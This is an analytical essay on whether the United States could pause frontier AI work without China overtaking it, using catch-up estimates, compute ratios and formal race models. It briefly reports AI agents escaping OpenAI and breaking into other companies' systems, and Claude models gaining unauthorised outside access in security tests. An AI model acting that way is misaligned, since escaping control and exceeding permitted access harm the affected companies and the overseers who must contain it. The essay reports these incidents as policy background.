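A six-month halt that began with the open letter on 22 March 2023 would have ended on 22 September. No other developer in Epoch AI's data had matched GPT-4 by then. Anthropic's best model was about five points short, and the best Chinese model was about 26 points short. The Future of Life Institute was therefore right that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

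The halt's effect after it ended depends on how much American work it would have delayed, which might have been very little. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that most people in the debate thought the companies needed more than six months of preparation before training their next big models anyway. The halt proposed in the 2023 letter would have allowed that preparation to continue. The first model to outscore GPT-4 came out five months after the halt would have ended.

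At the other extreme, a halt might have delayed every American model stronger than GPT-4 by six months. Claude 3 Opus would have come out at the end of August 2024. DeepSeek would have caught up with the American frontier in May, and in September Alibaba's model, at 129.3, would have been slightly ahead of Claude 3 Opus. This assumes that the Chinese labs learned nothing from the delayed American models. If they did, their own models would have been late too.

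The real effect would probably have been closer to the small delay, because few developers were ready to pass GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. But a short halt can matter long after it ends. A full six-month delay would have cut a 14-month lead to eight months and erased the four-month lead that Epoch AI found when the two countries were closest.

The leading company's head start over its rivals has shrunk since GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI could have stopped for 11 months before another company's public model passed its own. Since then, the median top-scoring model has held its place for about seven weeks, by Epoch AI's count. That probably understates how long a company could stop, because some models lost the top score to the same company's next model. Even so, a lab that tried Alexander's surgical pause alone would now have much less time than the United States as a whole.

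A month of lead also represents more progress than it did in 2023. Models that don't reason step by step before answering have gained only six points a year, according to Epoch AI, while the frontier has recently gained 14. At those rates, a six-month lead is now worth about seven points instead of three. China took 14 months to match GPT-4, but that figure can't be applied directly to a pause today.

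### What could break the estimates

None of the catch-up times above would hold if the follower stole the leader's weights. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a foreign state, and warns that China could get superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. It therefore thinks the United States might have a larger lead at that point if it slowed down while rushing to improve security than if it raced.

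Security would also limit slower kinds of copying. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread from leader to follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost or assess whether it is feasible.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months in both countries. Even if both freeze and the capability gap stays the same, the catch-up time shrinks because a follower that resumed later would have more chips. It falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year freeze and to 5.7 after a two-year freeze. If the follower already had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would need 4.4 months to close a six-month lead, because it would be repeating the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time.

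China is far from having that much compute, and its chip supply may well grow more slowly than Gan assumes. If the follower's research capacity grew at half the assumed rate, it would need 13.3 months to catch up. But large imports of American chips could quickly increase China's supply, so Washington's decisions on chip sales would affect how long the United States could pause without losing its lead.

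In Gan's fuller model, AI speeds up AI research, which becomes ten times as fast for the same compute between the start and end of the 18-month stretch. The leader covers the second half of the distance in the last three months, so a follower six months behind at the end would be less than halfway. This helps a leader that waits before pausing. If both sides race at full speed, the catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, so in this model the leader could pause late without losing much of the time it could gain.

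But the follower can also use AI in its research. In the simple example, if better tools doubled the speed of its own work when the leader halted, it would catch up in about eight months instead of 12. It wouldn't need to build those tools itself. Chinese researchers who got access to existing American models could use them to write code and run experiments.

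## Why do leaders fear losing their lead, and how strong is the case?

The United States could probably halt for several months, and perhaps for a year, before China drew level. Many American politicians and executives think that even this would be too dangerous. Their argument has four steps:

1. The United States stops and China doesn't.
2. China catches up, and perhaps overtakes.
3. The United States loses its security, or an authoritarian government gets to set the rules for AI.
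4. That harm outweighs whatever safety the pause gained.

### Who makes the argument

Critics of the 2023 letter made this argument within weeks. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that a six-month pause would simply benefit China. Three witnesses opposed a pause at a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing in April 2023: Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND, Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir and Josh Lospinoso of the security company Shift5. Matheny thought a verifiable international pause would be close to impossible to negotiate.

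The starkest fear is military. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that AI far beyond human ability will give its owner "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, thinks a country that loses its lead might never regain it. He contrasts AI with the Cold War arms race, as Thiessen (2026) reports in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind might keep losing ground.

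Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chips, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 has models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democracies then set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. The Chinese Communist Party uses them for hacking and automated repression, and Chinese companies win customers abroad with cheap AI. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them wrong.

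In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both voiced a fear of falling behind. Bessent was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China that month. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both governments to use the talks to discuss slowing down.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares the fear of losing the lead but also wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which angered some commentators in China, he argued that AI had started to speed up its own development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that escaped from OpenAI could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try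 to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are much more useful for this, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. But he wants the United States to keep its lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical response, quotes his passage on China, where he wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead and agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". He argued that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI in ways that American companies were carefully preventing, and that even if they avoided this, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

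On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought such a pause was very unlikely to happen and even less likely to last long, but wrote that "we should try".

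The December statement goes further than the November essay. One of Amodei's reasons for calling a pause undesirable was that it would delay AI's great benefits, which a global pause would do just as much as an American one. His main objection now seems to be that China wouldn't join.

He expects a "global slowdown" instead. Regulation would slow companies in democracies, while chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation would slow China enough for democracies to keep their lead. China would also slow itself down a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. The two sides might agree on some limits, such as a ban on the worst military uses.

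### Would China keep going?

Most people who want a pause don't want the United States to pause alone, as Scott Alexander pointed out in 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He quoted Pause AI, which he considers the most extreme group on this question, and which mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. The fear that a rival would keep going is therefore a poor objection to their proposal, but a better reason to doubt they can achieve it, since a mutual pause becomes unilateral if China cheats or the treaty collapses.

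Some serious advocates want the United States to pause first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out the AI Futures Project's view that American labs should pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious. The two governments would then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This plan risks only part of the American lead, if Washington can tell early enough that the talks have failed.

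Most safety measures are much milder than a pause. Alexander estimated that testing a model for dangerous abilities would cost about $25 million, while training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI labs told him that staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1% of training costs, and he guessed that the next round of rules might add another 1%. Together, these would reduce a tenfold American advantage in training compute over China's best model to about 9.8-fold. Alexander thought a tenfold advantage amounted to a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

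That estimate is for the laws that American legislators were debating in 2025. Stronger measures would slow companies down more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it lasted, it would delay those two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain. Still, Alexander's 2% would be a trivial loss from a raw lead of four to eight months, while a 90-day wait would be a significant one if China didn't slow down too.

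### Can a lead in chips replace a lead in models?

Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought argues that Americans should worry less about their lead in AI models, which is a few months, than about their lead in total compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the compute advantage at about nine to one, which could let the United States slow its research and still keep up.

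Any single lab has a smaller advantage, because several American companies share the country's chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because researchers can't do everything in parallel. This fits Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute (the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9). On these figures, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed with 29% of its chips, even if the Chinese lab used all of its own chips for research.

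The chips the United States didn't need for research could run AI in the economy and the armed forces. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses half a unit for research, it has half a unit left for everything else. If the United States matches that research, it has 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much as China. Parrack's figure of 17 assumes that the country as a whole matches China's research only once. If four American labs each used half a unit for research, the ratio would be 14.

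Other estimates of the compute advantage are somewhat lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the ratio at about seven to one. The table applies Parrack's arithmetic to each estimate, and to the ratio of about two to one that Alexander warns could result from free exports of American chips. Alexander's ratio compares the compute that each country would add in a year, so the total advantage would move toward it gradually.

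| Estimate | Total compute, US to China | Compute left after equal research, US to China |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack | 9 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| RAND | 6.4 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten, with free chip exports | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The argument holds whether the ratio is six or nine, but large chip exports would make it much weaker. Alexander also expects China to solve its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. For now, people who oppose safety rules because of China but support selling it advanced chips have their priorities backwards.

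Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips in one national project while American companies kept theirs separate. If the largest American lab had a fifth of US compute, it would have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project, instead of 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival. Its research would be only about a third faster than the project's.

Copying is a bigger problem. Parrack suggests that the United States could use twice as much compute for research as China and still increase its lead. By the square-root rule, American research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as China's own. But China also copies American work, and in Gan's simple model, a 1.4-times advantage would increase an existing lead only if copying supplied less than about 29% of China's progress. In the earlier example, where copying supplied 80%, a six-point lead would shrink to about 0.6 points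 and stay there.

Nobody has measured how much of each foreign release depends on what American models can already do in public. *America First*, an essay that describes itself as speculation, suggests doing so.

Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack describes this as several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China could field. The compute advantage is therefore a stronger reason to think the United States could withstand losing its lead in models than to think it would keep that lead. This argument would fail if China got so far ahead that one Chinese system could outdo nine American ones. In Gan's model, a leader with far more compute regains a lead lost during a three-year halt, which is a reason to doubt Brose's claim that a lost lead would be gone for good.

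### A lead in what?

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policymakers never specified what China would gain by being first to build human-level AI. Bauschard makes a similar complaint about Amodei. Different countries could lead in hacking, scientific research, robots and the number of factories using AI. Having the AI with the highest test scores doesn't make a country militarily dominant. To show that losing the lead is dangerous, someone has to name something one side could do to the other and explain why the other couldn't stop it.

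Anthropic gives a good example of why leaders fear losing their lead. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the same flaws to break into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months matters here because it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have an equally good tool.

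Drones are a weaker example because an army needs factories, parts, energy and trained soldiers as well as good software, and Alexander thinks China already beats the United States at most kinds of advanced manufacturing. In his account, China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind and hopes to win by putting them into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. If that is right, extending the lead in models by six months would do little to prevent the military defeat that Amodei describes. Anthropic also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

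The claim about rules depends heavily on timing. Anthropic expects AI to transform the world by 2028 and thinks the country ahead at that point will shape how everyone uses it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* says Anthropic has no basis for assuming that the next two years will decide the contest, and points out that Amodei published a version of the same two scenarios in January 2025. Anthropic also says the competition has no finish line. If so, a country that fell behind for a year would lose a year of influence, which is serious but much less so than permanent defeat.

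### A lead that leaks

A lead is also worth less if a rival can steal it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and research secrets. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both think slowing down would give the labs time to improve their security, though the labs would probably need help to withstand a foreign government.

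Racing also causes delays. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might avoid enough of these setbacks that the United States would lose no time.

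A pause could shrink America's lead, but OpenAI's experience doesn't show that it would. Anthropic and Google could keep working while OpenAI was stopped, so the lost weeks set OpenAI back more than the country. A rule that slowed every American lab would affect the national lead directly. The incidents do show that, without a planned pause, an unplanned one is a realistic possibility. A worse accident might lead the government to stop the whole industry at short notice, with no deal in place with China.

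### Losing control or losing the race

Even if China overtook a paused United States, the pause might have been worth it, depending on how much safer it made AI, how much it raised the chance of a Chinese victory, and how bad each outcome would be.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a race the United States has a 90% chance of building very powerful AI before China does. If the United States wins, it has a 10% chance of losing control of its system. China is less careful and would have a 15% chance of losing control if it won. An American pause cuts the American risk to 7%, but if the pause is too long, China's chance of finishing first rises from 10% to 30%. If both countries pause, China's risk falls by the same proportion as the American risk, to 10.5%.

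| Choice | China finishes first | The winner loses control | China finishes first and keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| US pauses for longer than its lead lasts | 30% | 9.4% | 25.5% |
| US pauses and restarts in time | 10% | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| Both pause | 10% | 7.4% | 9.0% |

The overlong pause lowers the chance of losing control by only 1.1 percentage points, because it makes the less careful country more likely to win. It raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 17 points, so it would be worthwhile only if losing control was at least 15 times as bad as a Chinese victory. Someone who expects loss of control to kill everyone might accept that ratio, but someone who expects it to cause a very expensive series of hacks would not. If the pause cut the American risk of losing control to 1% instead of 7%, the ratio would fall to about three.

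The strongest argument against pausing alone relies on Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would be less careful. Anthropic's evidence is that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety tests as of last year, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show that Chinese labs do less to prevent misuse, but they provide little evidence about who would lose control of an AI system. The best-known AI escapes of 2026 happened at an American company.

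Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI could escape human control, but when he writes about China, he treats AI as a weapon the state can control. This criticism isn't quite fair, because Amodei does say that Chinese projects would risk losing control. But AI powerful enough to let China dominate the world would also be hard for China to control, so the more dangerous someone thinks these systems are, the less reason they have to think the Chinese government would benefit from winning.

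People also disagree about how much time safety research needs. If Amodei is right that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, the United States could get much of that time by using up its lead. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. If so, the fear of China is a reason to negotiate, because neither racing nor pausing unilaterally would give researchers enough time. The 2025 proposal for a treaty to prevent premature superintelligence accepts that the treaty would give up the American lead, and argues that this is worthwhile.

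### Time to be careful and power over others

Leaders want a lead partly so they have time to be careful, which is the idea behind the surgical pause. Aschenbrenner means this when he writes that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", and Amodei wants his extra year or two for the same reason.

Leaders also want power over others. Anthropic hopes that a large lead would deter aggression, give the US leverage over China on trade as well as AI, and let democracies get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "critical breathing room", by which it means time to set rules and norms rather than to test models.

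Only the desire for power conflicts with fairness. The United States could have all the time it wanted without being ahead if everyone else slowed down too, but it can have power over others only while they are behind. Bauschard agrees that the United States must be able to defend itself against Chinese drones and cyberattacks, but rough equality might be enough for that. An overwhelming lead could even make the country less safe if it gave Beijing a reason to attack before the gap became permanent.

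The two motives are hard to separate, because a leader that only wants time for safety work may still want to stay ahead in case its rival cheats. But they lead to different views of a ceiling. If China joined a verified ceiling and then caught up with the United States, American researchers would still get their extra years, but Washington would lose most of the leverage that Anthropic describes. Amodei's December statement doesn't make clear whether he would accept that outcome. He supports a global pause, but he also wants to keep the chip controls that would stop China from catching up during one.

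A longer American lead would leave states far behind the United States and China with fewer AI suppliers to choose from, even if the United States used all of that time to make AI safer. Anthropic wants Washington to promote American chips and models abroad, so that other countries build their economies on American infrastructure before China can offer its own. RAND notes that a shortage of compute limits China's ability to sell AI services and chips abroad.

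## Does a closer race make developers less careful?

A pause that let China catch up could make American developers less careful once they started again, because they would no longer have a lead that gave them time for safety work. It could also make Chinese developers more careful, because they would no longer have to take risks to avoid losing. Researchers have modelled both effects mathematically. Their models describe races in which the competitors have made no agreements, so they apply mainly to the time before and after a pause, and to any state that stays outside it.

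### The leader's margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the simplest model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. No other team finishes its AI, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

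A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. The second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can raise its own safety until these two are equal. Beyond that point the second team would undercut it. So

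leader's safety = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

risk of disaster = 1 − Δ/*e*

A margin of 1 is as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Leader's margin | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages show the direction of the effect clearly, but they aren't forecasts, so they don't mean that two equally good AI companies are certain to cause a disaster. A leader needs a wide margin to be careful without losing the race. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft paper, similarly finds that a big enough lead can let the leading team be as careful as society would want and still win.

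In this model, the third team has no effect on the leader as long as it stays third. But a race with more teams is likely to have a smaller gap between the top two. If enmity is 1 and capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A ceiling could have a similar effect by letting several developers reach the same level. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It finds that splitting the same resources among more companies makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. It also finds that if the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

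The effect of a closer race depends heavily on whether the teams are companies or countries. The leading company's closest rival is usually another American company, which is much closer behind than China is. If each company decides how careful to be, American competition already leaves the leader with little margin, so China's catching up would change little about how careful the leader is. The margin over China would matter more if the US government controlled the pace of all the American labs.

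### Luck and secrecy

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model to two states and adds luck. Luck matters less when the decisiveness of the race, *m*, is higher. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2, and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, so states are generally more careful.

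The effect of a smaller gap between two states depends on what they know. If their capabilities are public, a smaller gap raises the risk, which is highest when they are level. If each state knows only its own capability, neither can react to the gap. A weak state then assumes it is probably behind and cuts corners, while a strong state assumes it is ahead and takes more care.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that ignorance is safest. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team's capability is public. Luck can make private knowledge more dangerous than public knowledge. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. In a less decisive race, knowing that a rival is far away reduces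 the risk.

Developers in the United States and China have only partial information about each other's progress. Anyone can test the released models, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how good the unreleased ones are. American developers might therefore respond as if China had caught up when it hadn't, or fail to notice when it had.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a state can react strongly to a rival's lead that doesn't exist, but weaker evidence about care, because building missiles faster isn't the same as skipping safety checks.

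The Manhattan Project is a closer match. Its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was very unlikely but remained uneasy until they tested the bomb in 1945. They pressed on partly because they feared a German bomb. But a leader can be careless even with no serious rival left. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also cite the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

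The 2023 model also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, both states take fewer, because each state's precautions slow only itself but make both safer. The assumption that either state can cause a disaster seems more realistic for AI. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026 although no one had won a race, and a badly controlled Chinese system could do the same even if China were behind.

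### When the trailing state gambles

Being behind can also make a state reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. Knowledge has three levels. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of moving up one level, and it decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait. Deploying a more powerful version improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. Deployment is completely safe only at the top level.

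In this model, knowledge makes a state both stronger and safer. In one of the paper's examples, a state at the first level has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys the best version it can build, while a state at the second level can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% chance.

An example with invented numbers shows why a trailing state might rush. Suppose it is certain to lose the race if it waits. If it rushes, it has a 10% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and an 80% chance of losing anyway. Suppose also that a disaster does the state 100 points of harm, a defeat 60 and a win none. Rushing then does 58 points of harm on average (10% of 100 plus 80% of 60), slightly less than the 60 from waiting, so the state rushes. If defeat did only 40 points of harm, rushing would average 42, and the state would wait.

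A smaller gap therefore lowers the risk only if enmity is high and the trailing state has a decent chance of winning with the technology it already has. In that case, the trailing state gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it has caught up. Its gamble can also push the leader to deploy early, to end the race before the other side causes a disaster. If either condition fails, the trailing state holds back while it is behind, and the risk rises if it catches up.

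Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. The runner slightly behind is the most tempted to cheat, because those far behind give up and those level with each other have a fair chance of winning honestly. A long ceiling is therefore worrying because it could bring states far behind the United States and China close enough to take risks with safety, even if it doesn't bring them level. In the earlier three-state example, the third state climbs from 30 to 80 during a five-year ceiling at 100.

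The United States and China seem to meet both conditions, since hostility between them is high and Chinese models are only months behind. But the benefit of catching up depends on the trailing state learning to handle the technology along the way. A state that catches up through its own research will have seen many of its systems fail. If it steals a finished model instead, it skips that experience and may match the leader's capability with only a beginner's understanding of the dangers.

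### An experiment with paired players

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and told them to act as companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2 (100 units of the game's currency), or the players split it if they tied.

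Unsafe moves put only the player who made them at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

At the 90% maximum, players had good reason to cooperate. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7. But players also had good reason to cheat a little, because a single Unsafe move against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback.

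The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, they registered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The results didn't support this. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, added later, the figure was 64%. A separate gambling task that measured willingness to take risks didn't predict people's choices in the race either.

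The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied each other. A player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), and a similar estimate was not significant in another (p = 0.113). But players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. These patterns come from exploring the data after the study's predictions had failed, so they need to be tested in a new experiment.

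These results are weak evidence about how governments would behave. The players were ordinary adults, mostly in their twenties and thirties, playing for a few pounds. Governments decide slowly, with advisers, intelligence reports and domestic critics. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer that loses control of a powerful AI could harm everyone. The copying result is the most likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend much on the details of the game. If it does, an American pause that China could see might encourage some restraint there, and visible American corner-cutting would discourage it.

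The two-team models have a different weakness because they treat a state as one decision-maker with a fixed level of enmity and a clear choice between speed and safety. In reality, companies and governments want different things, and some safety work also makes products better. The models can show which conditions change the answer, but not how large the risk is, because nobody has measured Δ, *e* or *m* for the United States and China.

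### When losing looks as bad as disaster

In all three race models, more enmity never makes a race safer and often makes it more dangerous. In the 2013 formula, doubling enmity increases the risk exactly as much as halving the leader's margin. In the table above, a margin of 0.4 at enmity 0.5 gives a 20% risk, and either change raises it to 60%.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country racing to build AI far beyond human ability could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. On loss of control, it quotes *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. That paper recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and argues that similar thinking could lead officials to "tolerate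 a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. This is a prediction, and the passage gives no example of an official who has made that choice. But the attitude it describes corresponds to an enmity close to 1, or even above it, where a leader would need a very wide margin to be careful.

Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing to build such AI. They think that Americans, many of them in the technology industry, have promoted most of the talk of a race, and that this talk could push China into one. If they are right, Chinese developers may be less desperate than the gambling state in the 2022 model, and catching up would do less to calm them. American developers could still cut corners, because their care depends on how close they believe the race is and how badly they want to win.

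Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States would spend a lead on safety. They argue that the Trump administration has said it wants to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether very powerful AI would do what people intend. A wide lead allows the leader to be careful but doesn't require it. In the models, the leader is as careful as its lead allows because it fears a disaster, and a government that doesn't believe in the danger would not have that reason to be careful.

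### What changes when the leader pauses

While a ceiling holds, the leader can't respond to a shrinking margin by rushing out a more powerful system. The trailing state can still rush, but only towards abilities that the leader's systems already have. That could be dangerous if the trailing state handles them badly, though much less so than a race to build something new. A leader that slows down alone is in a worse position, because it can speed up again whenever its shrinking margin makes it nervous.

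The main danger comes when the ceiling ends. If the leader's margin has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 in the meantime, the 2013 formula gives a risk of 80% at enmity 1, up from 20%. To cancel this out, either safety research done during the pause would have to make AI a quarter as likely to cause a disaster at every level of precaution, or enmity would have to fall to 0.25. A freeze would avoid the problem because the leader would restart with its original margin, but it would also leave the trailing state in the position where, according to the 2022 model, it is most tempted to gamble.

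Safety research can backfire if it only partly succeeds. In one of the 2022 paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, but hold back if the chance is above about 20%. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer but could raise the total risk, because the states would stop being cautious. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, so it is a reason to end a pause late rather than early.

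Sharing safety research would help in most of these cases. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns. A trailing state that received this research could become more careful without first catching up. The research would be particularly useful to states that had downloaded or stolen a powerful model and had never learned how to control one.

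## Does letting others catch up make the bargain fairer?

Apart from any safety benefit, a ceiling that lets trailing states catch up might be fairer than a freeze. There are three separate arguments for this: that the leader should bear most of the burden, that a single limit treats every state alike, and that trailing states could willingly agree to it.

### The leader pays first

One argument assumes that a pause is a burden, and that most of it should fall on whoever did most to create the danger and is best able to deal with it. Climate negotiators call a similar principle "common but differentiated responsibilities", and under it rich countries agreed to cut emissions before poor ones. American AI developers seem to fit the description, because they have the most money and chips and their systems caused the best-known incidents of 2026. One was the escape of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic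 also disclosed in September that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during security tests (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

In the three-state example, the leader starts with 100 points of capability, the second state with 85 and the third with 30. The table shows how many points each would give up compared with having no limit.

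| Design | Leader | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, after one year | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling, after three years | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Ceiling, after five years | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Freeze, after five years | 100 | 75 | 50 |

A ceiling, then, divides the loss among developers roughly as the argument requires. The division fits the argument less well the longer the ceiling lasts, because the second state bears more than a third of the total loss after five years.

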